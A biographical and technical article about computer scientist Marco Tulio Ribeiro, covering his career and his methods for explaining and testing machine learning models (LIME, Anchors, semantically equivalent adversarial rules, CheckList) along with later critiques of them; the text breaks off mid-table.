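# Marco Tulio Ribeiro: his career and his research on explaining and testing machine learning models

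## Career, collaborators and awards

Marco Tulio Ribeiro is a computer scientist who works on ways for people to understand, test and correct machine learning models. He studied in Brazil, earned his doctorate at the University of Washington in Seattle, and has since worked at Microsoft and Google. His two best-known methods are LIME (2016), which explains a single prediction of any model, and CheckList (2020), which tests language software one ability at a time. He has described his research as mostly "helping humans interact with machine learning models meaningfully". An O'Reilly author note from his student years, *Marco Tulio Ribeiro*, has nearly the same description, so his aim has changed little.

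Most of this work starts from the problem that a model can do well in testing for bad reasons. A spam filter, for example, is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, here spam or ordinary mail. Suppose its builders have 1,000 correctly labeled emails, train it on 800 and keep back 200 for testing. If it labels 196 of those 200 correctly, its held-out accuracy is 98%. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples kept back from training but drawn from the same source.

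Now suppose the builders took all the ordinary mail from one firm's staff, whose signatures include the firm's name, and all the spam from a public archive. The classifier may have learned only that the firm's name means ordinary mail. Testing it on the 200 held-out emails would not reveal this fault, because they came from the same two sources. If so, the classifier would send every message to the spam folder at a second firm, where no signature contains that name.

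Looking inside the model may not help the builders, because many classifiers are black-box models, whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are secret or too complex to read. The builders can still experiment. When they delete the firm's name from an ordinary email, the label changes to spam, and when they paste the name into a real spam message, the label changes to not spam. These two edits give strong evidence of the fault. Such a check is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model because it uses only inputs and outputs. LIME automates small changes like these around one prediction, and CheckList gives testers a systematic way to write many such checks.

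Language models have a version of the same problem. These newer systems are trained on text and can produce, continue or classify it. A user can give one the spam job by writing a prompt, an instruction such as "Is this email spam? Answer yes or no." Nobody trained the model on the first firm's mail, so it doesn't have that shortcut, but it may have others, and a small change in the wording of the prompt may change its answer.

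### Study in Brazil

Ribeiro studied at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Belo Horizonte. From 2009 to 2011 he was an undergraduate researcher in its e-Speed laboratory under Wagner Meira Jr., according to his online professional profile, *Marco Túlio Ribeiro*. He first studied spam, and he and his colleagues built Spam Miner, an online system for tracking spam campaigns in real time, and demonstrated it at the KDD data-mining conference in Paris.

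The 2011 paper *Spam detection using web page content* examined the web pages that messages linked to, because spammers can keep rewording the messages themselves to get past a filter. Ribeiro and his co-authors collected these pages and used a "lazy associative classifier" to find rules in their content that separated spam from legitimate mail. This type of classifier works out new rules for each message. They found that the linked pages usefully supplemented SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter.

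His master's thesis was on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs or people to follow. He finished the degree in one year and one month instead of the usual two years. Most recommenders of the time were designed only for accuracy, meaning that they suggested things the user would like. Ribeiro wanted suggestions that were also new to the user and different from one another. These aims conflict with accuracy because the safest way to be accurate is to recommend what everybody already knows.

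The thesis used Pareto efficiency, an idea from economics, to handle the conflict. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. If system A scores 0.30 for accuracy, 0.50 for novelty and 0.40 for diversity, and B scores 0.28, 0.50 and 0.35, then A dominates B and nobody has a reason to use B. If C scores 0.25, 0.60 and 0.40, neither A nor C dominates the other, and the choice depends on how much the user cares about novelty. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier.

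Ribeiro and his co-authors applied the idea in two ways. In the first they merged the ranked lists of several existing recommenders into one. In the second they built hybrids, in which the score of item $i$ for user $u$ is a weighted sum of the scores from $n$ existing recommenders:

$$s(u,i) = w_1 s_1(u,i) + w_2 s_2(u,i) + \dots + w_n s_n(u,i)$$

An evolutionary search then looked for sets of weights on the frontier by keeping and varying the best candidates over many rounds. The operator could pick different points on the frontier for users with different needs. On music and film data, the 2014 journal version reported gains over earlier multi-objective methods of 10.4% to 10.9% in accuracy, 5.7% to 7.5% in novelty and 1.6% to 4.2% in diversity. This work already treated accuracy as one measure among several, although it was not about explaining models.

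### Doctorate at Washington

Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh advised Ribeiro at the University of Washington. The LIME paper, *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, came out in 2016. That year the three wrote *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a workshop paper in which they argued for explaining models without relying on their internal workings. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule, followed in 2018.

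*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* did too, and it shifted the emphasis from explaining models to finding their bugs. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language. The paper's rules reword a sentence without changing its meaning, yet cause a model to change its answer. The CSAuthors bibliography *Marco Túlio Ribeiro* lists his doctoral thesis, also from 2018, as *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, a title that includes both explaining and testing models.

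### Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind

After his doctorate, Ribeiro joined Microsoft Research. Bylines show he was there by 2020, when the CheckList paper appeared, and still there in March 2023, when *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with 13 others, presented an early study of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In these years he worked less on explaining single predictions and more on finding and repairing faults across a whole model.

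By May 2024, when his online profile listed Google DeepMind, he had moved to that company, Google's main AI laboratory. The move therefore came within 14 months after the GPT-4 study. He published less from about the same time. The CSAuthors bibliography has twelve entries for 2023 (some works appear twice, as a preprint and as a published paper), none for 2024 and one for 2025.

Ribeiro's only listed paper from 2025 is *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, June 2025), which tests how well language models diagnose difficult medical cases when they must ask for each piece of information. It lists Ribeiro as one of six equal first contributors and gives his affiliation as Microsoft AI. Mustafa Suleyman, also a co-author, leads that division, which is separate from Microsoft Research.

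### His present post

Public sources conflict on where Ribeiro works now. As late as July 2026, he described himself online as a researcher at Google DeepMind and an affiliate assistant professor at the University of Washington. Universities usually give affiliate titles to people whose main job is elsewhere, so he could hold the second post while working for any employer. But the publication list below this description stopped at 2023 and left out the diagnosis paper, so he had probably not updated the page for some time.

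The Microsoft evidence is newer, but not decisive either. A copy of the diagnosis paper by Nori and colleagues, dated September 1, 2025, has the same "Microsoft AI" byline, printed once for all 15 authors. The label seems fairly loose, since it also covers Eric Horvitz, who is chief scientific officer of Microsoft as a whole. *Science* published the study on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The website accompanying the *Science* version, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, has only the word "Microsoft" under the full list of names.

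The papers are good evidence that Ribeiro was working with Microsoft AI by June 2025. They do not establish where he was at the end of 2026, because a byline normally records where people did the work, and they may have done it well before a journal published it. His own description is too out of date to show where he was then.

### Collaborators

Guestrin and Singh were Ribeiro's collaborators during his doctorate, and both later worked with him on CheckList. Guestrin held the Amazon Professorship of Machine Learning at Washington and is now at Stanford. He also co-founded Turi, which made tools for building machine learning applications, and became a senior director at Apple after Apple bought the company. Stanford University's page *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin* lists LIME among the open-source projects his team released, along with XGBoost, a widely used program for training classifiers. Guestrin's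 background in software tools may help explain why LIME reached so many practitioners, since Ribeiro released working code with the paper. Singh, now a professor at the University of California, Irvine, kept working with Ribeiro for longer. In 2023 they co-authored a paper on ART, a system in which a language model splits a task into steps and uses outside tools for some of them.

Tongshuang Wu was a doctoral student at the University of Washington when she began working with Ribeiro, and is now at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of their joint projects help people examine models. Errudite (2019) lets an analyst define a group of errors precisely and count them across the whole dataset, whereas analysts usually formed an impression from a small sample. Polyjuice (2021) generates altered versions of a sentence so that the analyst can see which alterations change a model's output. Wu was the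 second author of CheckList, and in 2023 she led ScatterShot, which helps users choose worked examples for a prompt.

Scott Lundberg was already known for SHAP when he and Ribeiro became regular co-authors. SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, is a feature attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. As equal first authors, the two wrote AdaTest (2022), which describes a system in which a language model proposes tests and a person decides which to keep. That year, with Shikhar Murty and Christopher Manning of Stanford, they also tried correcting a model's mistakes with instructions in plain English. Lundberg also co-wrote ART, the GPT-4 study and the diagnosis paper.

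Ribeiro and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research shared an interest in how far people can rely on a model. In 2020, they and other researchers published a study of programs that answer questions about pictures. The team also asked the programs simpler sub-questions. A program that correctly says a banana is ripe should also be able to answer that it is yellow, and if it can't, it may have reached the right answer by a shortcut. A year later, Ribeiro and Kamar took part in a study of whether explanations help a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either does alone. Kamar was also an author of the GPT-4 study.

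Harsha Nori, like Ribeiro, came to the medical work from explainable machine learning. He develops InterpretML, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building interpretable models and explaining opaque ones. In 2020 he, Ribeiro, Lundberg and others taught a tutorial on explainable machine learning at KDD. The three also worked on the GPT-4 study and the diagnosis paper, which lists Nori as first author.

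### Awards and writing on research

Ribeiro's papers have won five awards at conferences and workshops. Guestrin and Singh co-authored four of the winning papers, and Wu co-authored two.

| Year | Venue | Award | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | KDD (data mining) | Audience appreciation award | *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (LIME) |
| 2016 | Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, at ICML (machine learning) | Best paper | *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* |
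| 2018 | ACL (computational linguistics) | Honourable mention for best paper | *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* |
| 2020 | ACL | Best paper | *Beyond Accuracy* (CheckList) |
| 2023 | IUI (intelligent user interfaces) | Honourable mention for best paper | *ScatterShot* |

The 2020 prize is the most important because it is the top award at the field's main conference. It went to a paper about testing, in a year when the field was mostly focused on building larger models.

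Ribeiro has also written blog posts about how to do research. He wrote a set on picking a project for an intern and then put them online in case others found them useful. Another post is about writing.

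## Explaining single predictions: LIME and Anchors

LIME and Anchors explain a single prediction of a classifier by changing the input many times and recording the output each time. LIME, a feature attribution method, gives each part of the input a score, while Anchors gives an if-then rule.

### How LIME works

The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" is the important word. A classifier may be far too complicated for anyone to summarise, but close to one particular input it may behave simply, much as a short piece of a curve looks like a straight line. The method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, has six steps:

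1. LIME splits the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, known as superpixels.
2. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. Switching off a word means deleting it, and switching off a patch means painting it grey.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the category in question.
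4. It gives each copy a closeness value, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model to these results. The close copies count most, and the model may use only a few parts.
6. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores that the user sees.

The spam filter had learned to treat a firm's name, here "Norvik", as a sign of ordinary mail, so it would let through the spam message "Free prize, Norvik". The numbers in this table are invented.

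| Words kept | Probability of ordinary mail | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| free, prize, Norvik (the original) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| prize, Norvik | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| free, Norvik | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| free, prize | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Norvik | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| prize | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| free | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A linear model that fits these results starts at 0.20, adds 0.70 if "Norvik" is present, and subtracts 0.10 for "free" and 0.05 for "prize". If the user asks for only two words, LIME keeps "Norvik" and "free", with scores of about +0.70 and −0.10. The user can see that the filter accepted the message because of the firm's name.

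A linear formula fits these numbers exactly, so the closeness values make no difference. Few real classifiers can be matched exactly by a linear formula. For the others, the closeness values determine which copies the formula must match best.

Formally, the explanation of an input $x$ is the model $\hat{g}$ that solves

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\, L(g) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for the category, $g$ is a candidate explanation, and $G$ is the set of candidates, in this case all linear models. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. It is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ parts and infinite if it uses more. The local loss $L(g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$:

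$$L(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of altered copies. The classifier reads copy $i$ as $z_i$, while $z_i'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which of the copy's parts are on. $\pi_i$ is the copy's closeness, given by the formula on the right, called the kernel. $D$ measures distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. In the table, $D$ is the square root of the number of deleted words and $\sigma$ is 1, so a copy with one word missing has closeness $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

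Searching every possible choice of $K$ parts would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refits its linear model on those parts alone. Most of the time is spent querying the classifier. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

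Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. First, the readable parts into which it divides an input may not be able to explain the prediction. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the picture explains why. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear explanation will be faithful.

### Choosing which examples to show

One explanation can't show whether a whole model is sound, and nobody has time to read thousands. SP-LIME, where SP stands for "submodular pick", chooses a small set. The user sets a budget of $B$ explanations. SP-LIME explains every input in a collection and gives each word $j$ an overall importance

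$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in the explanation of input $i$. It then looks for the $B$ inputs whose explanations together include words of the greatest total importance. Each word counts only once, so a second email with the same explanation as the first adds nothing. Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large collections. SP-LIME instead adds one input at a time, always the one that raises the total most, and this shortcut reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

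### The 2016 experiments

The first experiment tested whether LIME finds the words a classifier uses. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that each used at most ten words for any review. LIME consistently recovered more than 90% of those words.

They then looked at a classifier trained on posts from two online newsgroups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. Its held-out accuracy was 94.0%, but it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The researchers made a second version of the classifier after removing many such words by hand. Although its held-out accuracy was lower, at 88.6%, it generalized better, scoring 69.0% on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, compared with 57.3% for the original.

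The researchers tested whether people with no training in machine learning could do better. Online workers saw the two classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, with six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. The researchers tested each combination of explanation method and method for picking posts with 100 people. People chose well with every combination, including those that used a simpler explanation method, and best with LIME explanations of posts that SP-LIME had picked.

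In the next experiment, workers improved the bad classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each marked words in ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person. Five new people then worked on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which made 250 final classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes in all and removed about 200 words when SP-LIME picked the posts. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about those pages.

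The best-known experiment used photographs of huskies and wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any of 60 further pictures that had snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

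| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers planted the fault themselves, though the study is often retold as though LIME had found it in a real system. The fault was also easy to show, because snow fills a large and visible part of a picture. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

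### Anchors

LIME doesn't show which other inputs its explanation of a prediction applies to, a weakness its inventors set out to fix two years later. For example, LIME may give "not" a positive score in "This movie is not bad", which is correct for that sentence. A reader may then expect "not" to have a positive effect in other reviews, but it has the opposite effect in "This movie is not good".

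*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addressed this with a rule that specifies when it applies. For the first sentence, the rule is that if the text contains "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost always predict a positive review. If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply and the reader should draw no conclusion.

A rule $A$ has two measures of quality:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

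In these formulas, $D$ is the process that generates altered copies $z$ of the input $x$, not a distance as before. For text, it replaces words with others of the same part of speech. Among the copies that satisfy the rule, precision is the share that get the same prediction as the original. Coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy the rule. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical study of the method, gives a restaurant-review example in which a four-word rule has precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12.

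The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates in each round. Measuring every candidate thoroughly would take too many queries, so the search concentrates on the candidates hardest to tell apart. It accepts a rule if the rule's precision reaches a set level (95% in the paper) with 95% confidence. It then returns the accepted rule with the greatest coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, looked for the shortest precise rule instead.

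The rules can reveal a model's errors. For one photograph of a dog, a program that answers questions about pictures had the single-word anchor "What". It replied "dog" to both "What animal is featured in this picture?" and "What floor is featured in this picture?"

In the user study, 26 students predicted what a model would do with new inputs. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers told them to predict only when very confident. In two tasks, the models predicted income and rearrest after prison. In the other two, the model answered questions about a picture. The table shows the results after the students had seen one explanation.

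| Task | Correct when they predicted: LIME | Correct when they predicted: Anchors | Share of cases predicted: LIME | Share of cases predicted: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

On the first picture, students with a LIME explanation were right less often than students with none, who scored 61.5%. Anchors users were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income prediction against 28.5 for LIME users, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. But Anchors users made far fewer predictions. Much of the benefit came from knowing when not to predict, which the method is designed to help users do. After a second explanation on the income task, LIME users scored higher, at 89.9% against 87.4% for Anchors users.

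Anchors works poorly for borderline cases. In one example from the 2018 paper, the model gave a person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine of that person's twelve recorded attributes. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using LIME for these cases. High precision is also promised only for the artificial copies, which may look little like real inputs. According to an undated guide from the Alan Turing Institute, the method is also slow on inputs with many features and has to divide continuous quantities, such as age, into bands. *MAnchors* (2025) describes a way to speed up the method by storing old rules and adapting them to new inputs.

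### Unstable scores

Because LIME picks its altered copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. The 2016 paper called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later tests were less favorable. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs on a single case from a breast cancer dataset, each listing the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

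The obvious reply is to use more copies. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that, for a linear model, the scores stabilize as the number of copies grows. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number of copies is enough, but that number grows exponentially with the number of features. It is an upper limit, so fewer may be enough in practice. For text classifiers, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that moving away from the default of 5,000 copies made explanations 16% to 28.5% less similar on average, with a larger effect for long documents.

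More copies also require more queries, which take a lot of computation when the model is large. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions a remedy that takes less computation: fixing the random seed so that every run draws the same copies. This makes the answer repeatable, but a different seed might still give a different one. *BayLIME* (2020) instead uses Bayesian statistics to make the scores more stable.

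### What the scores mean

LIME's scores may mislead even with unlimited copies. Garreau and von Luxburg studied the version of LIME for tables of numbers, which sorts each feature into bands and checks whether a copy falls in the same band as the original. For a linear model, though, they found that the average scores are proportional to the model's true sensitivity to each feature, and that features the model ignores score zero.

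But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature and depends on the kernel width. In their example, the model was $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, so both features mattered equally, but the theoretical scores were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They knew of no principled way to choose the width, and they advised against reading much into the size of the scores.

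Their proof assumes a linear model and a slightly different distance from the one in Ribeiro's software. But a linear model should be the easiest case for LIME, and they expected it to behave worse on complicated models. A follow-up paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analysed the default software and confirmed that LIME ignores features that a linear model doesn't use. It also found misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into blocks, as decision trees do. The results for text are more favourable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proved that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

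### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University objects to explaining black-box models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that an explanation can't match the model perfectly, because then it could replace the model. If explanations are right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% are wrong. An explanation may also reproduce the model's answers while using different features. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation could rely on race even if the model never uses it.

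Rudin's alternative is to start by building models that people can read. Her main example compares such a model with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate.

Ribeiro and his co-authors had already given part of an answer in the Anchors paper, where they wrote that almost no readable rule system suits text or images because there are too many possible features. Rudin accepts that readability is harder to define for images but holds that designers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy. Her argument is strong for tables of meaningful facts, as in the COMPAS case, where a court has little reason to prefer a black box with an explanation attached.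 Her argument is less useful to someone who has to check a model that they did not build and cannot replace.

### Two studies that limit the early claims

Ribeiro later helped test his own method under harder conditions. Explanations are difficult to check because nobody knows what a complicated model really relies on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by controlling what a model could learn from photographs of birds. They assigned one of two labels to each photograph at random, so the bird itself was useless as a clue. Then they altered the pictures with one of the labels, for example by blurring part of them or adding a watermark. A neural network that still labelled nearly every picture correctly had to be using the alteration.

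They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them passed 95% accuracy. For those networks, a good explanation should place almost all of its score inside the altered area. None of the five methods they tested, including LIME and SHAP, did so consistently. SHAP did best, but it placed only 69% of its score there on average when the area filled 40% of the picture. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but did poorly when the clue was its absence. LIME can hide a watermark by greying it out, but it cannot add one.

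This result weakens the lesson people draw from the husky example. The main promise of such methods was that they could find hidden shortcuts, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that their results "cast doubt on this capability". They recommended that developers first do a dry run by training a model that must use a known feature and checking whether the explanation identifies that feature. This tests the explanations themselves, in the same spirit as Ribeiro's work on testing language software.

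The other study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), tested whether explanations improve people's decisions. Earlier experiments had found that they did, but in those experiments the AI system was more accurate alone than when a person worked with it, so it would have been better to leave the person out. Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, book reviews or answers to questions from a law school entrance test. Some workers saw only the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. LIME produced the automatic explanations for the reviews.

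On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the system's confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer. The difference was not significant, and the other two tasks showed the same pattern. Explanations written by a human expert brought no significant gain either, so improving the explanations doesn't seem to solve the problem.

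For the beer reviews and the law questions, the averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the system's answer helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, because it made them more likely to agree either way. The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong, people did 5% better with explanations than with its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues thought this might be because most of its mistakes there were obvious. The 2016 experiments had asked people to judge a classifier as a whole, using explanations chosen to show how it typically behaved. There is much less evidence that LIME helps people decide whether to accept a single answer.

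### LIME in 2025

People still use LIME despite these problems. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025, with applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. They sort LIME's problems into five groups: explanations can be insufficiently local, fail to match the model, be hard to read, change from run to run, or take too long to produce.

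Researchers have responded with many variants of LIME. The survey lists 48, including Anchors, for data as varied as heart traces, music and graphs. *Green LIME* (2025), for example, tries to reduce the number of queries by choosing the altered copies more carefully, because many random ones are too far from the original to matter. Knab and colleagues also suggest using large language models to write more natural altered copies of a text.

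They criticize how researchers have tested the variants. About half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare a new one only with the original LIME. A practitioner who wants a more reliable LIME therefore has dozens to choose from but little evidence about which is best.

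## Testing and repairing language software

LIME and Anchors explain a prediction that someone has already chosen to look at. Ribeiro's later methods help people find inputs that a model gets wrong and then repair the model. Most of these later methods are for software that processes text.

### Rewordings that change the answer

A program that answers questions about pictures replied "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" when the question used the British spelling "colour". *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a way to find such faults automatically, using only the program's inputs and outputs.

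Their method translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back again, which produces many candidate rewordings. It gives each rewording $x'$ of a sentence $x$ a score for closeness of meaning:

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

$P(x'|x)$ is the probability that the round trip turns $x$ into $x'$, and $P(x|x)$ is the probability that it returns the original. The division is necessary because each rewording has a low probability when a sentence has many good ones. If a rewording scores above a threshold and changes the model's answer, the method turns it into a search-and-replace rule, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. The method discards rules that alter the meaning more than 10% of the time. It then picks a small set of the remaining rules that causes many different mistakes, much as SP-LIME picks examples, and a person makes the final check.

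The "Which" rule turned 3.9% of the picture program's correct answers into wrong ones, because none of the program's training questions began with that word. Together with three similar rules, it did this to more than 10%. Small changes also affected a program that answers questions about a passage of text. It gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km, but answered "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended in two question marks.

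The researchers asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to write up to ten rules each, and then to vet the automatic ones. On the picture task, the experts' own rules turned 3.0% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 14.2% for the automatic rules they accepted. On a second task, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, the figures were 3.3% and 10.9%. Vetting rules also took less time than writing them. But the experts accepted fewer than nine of the 20 automatic picture rules on average, because the scoring missed some changes of meaning, such as "on" becoming "in". The method also worked only on single sentences and rarely changed their structure.

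To repair the models, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained. The error rate on reworded questions about pictures fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, with no significant change in held-out accuracy. The same rules produced both the new training examples and the reworded test questions, so the drop is good evidence that retraining removed those faults, but not that it removed others.

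### How CheckList works

Rewording inputs reveals only inconsistency, so it can miss the fault in a model that always misunderstands "not". *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which won the 2020 ACL prize, introduced CheckList, a method that covers a much wider range of faults. CheckList borrows behavioural testing from software engineering. A behavioural test checks whether a model responds as it should to inputs written to probe one ability, without looking at how the model works inside.

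The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are abilities, and the paper suggests ten to start with:

- vocabulary
- synonyms and opposites
- robustness to typing errors
- names of people and places
- fairness
- the order of events
- negation
- working out whom "he" or "she" refers to
- working out who did what to whom
- logic

The columns are three types of test. The examples below are for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

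| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple inputs with known answers | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not matter | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline | Same prediction |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a known effect | Add "You are lame." to the message | No more positive than before |

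Invariance and directional tests compare the model's output before and after a change to the input. They need no correct labels, so a tester can run them on any set of real messages. To avoid counting trivial differences, the researchers recorded an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

Minimum functionality tests take more writing, so CheckList lets testers use templates. One negation template in the paper is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." If a tester supplies two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two positive verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"), the software generates 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". A model should label all 12 negative. If it labels nine positive or neutral, its failure rate is 9/12, or 75%. With longer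 word lists, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the cases in this test.

A language model can suggest more words for the lists. Given "I really ___ the flight", it produces "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive and negative verbs and can reuse them in other tests.

### What it found in 2020

The researchers tested sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models widely used in research, after training them further on film reviews. The table gives the failure rates for some of the tests.

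| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation: "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Late negation: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Change of mind: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Replacing one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
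| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

The research models did better than the commercial ones on most tests, even though they had learned from film reviews and the test messages were about airlines. The main exception was neutral text, which their training data did not include.

Another task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate than humans on the standard benchmark for this task, but RoBERTa failed 78.0% of cases like "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?", which have different meanings. BERT failed 98.0% of cases where the only difference was "before" in one question and "after" in the other.

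A larger BERT model showed a gender bias when tested on reading comprehension. Given sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was, it wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The bias was reversed for secretaries.

These figures come from systems that the researchers queried in November 2019, with similar results the following April. Current models are far more capable, so the figures are not a guide to them. The figures also don't measure how often customers met errors at the time, because each test deliberately concentrates on one construction. A service can fail every sentence with a late negation and still do well on ordinary reviews if few of them contain one.

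### Who benefits from the grid

The grid was useful even to people who already tested their model heavily. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service had its own tests for negation and emojis, and had gone through many rounds of customer complaints and fixes. In a session of about five hours, the team thought up roughly 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many previously unknown bugs. Some of the tests were new to the researchers too, such as those for hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". Ribeiro worked for the same company and helped write the code, and there was no comparison group. The session therefore shows that CheckList can add something to a mature testing process, but not how much.

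The controlled study gives a better measure. Eighteen people with experience of language software had two hours to test BERT on the paired questions. Six worked unaided, six had the list of abilities, and six had both the list and the templates.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
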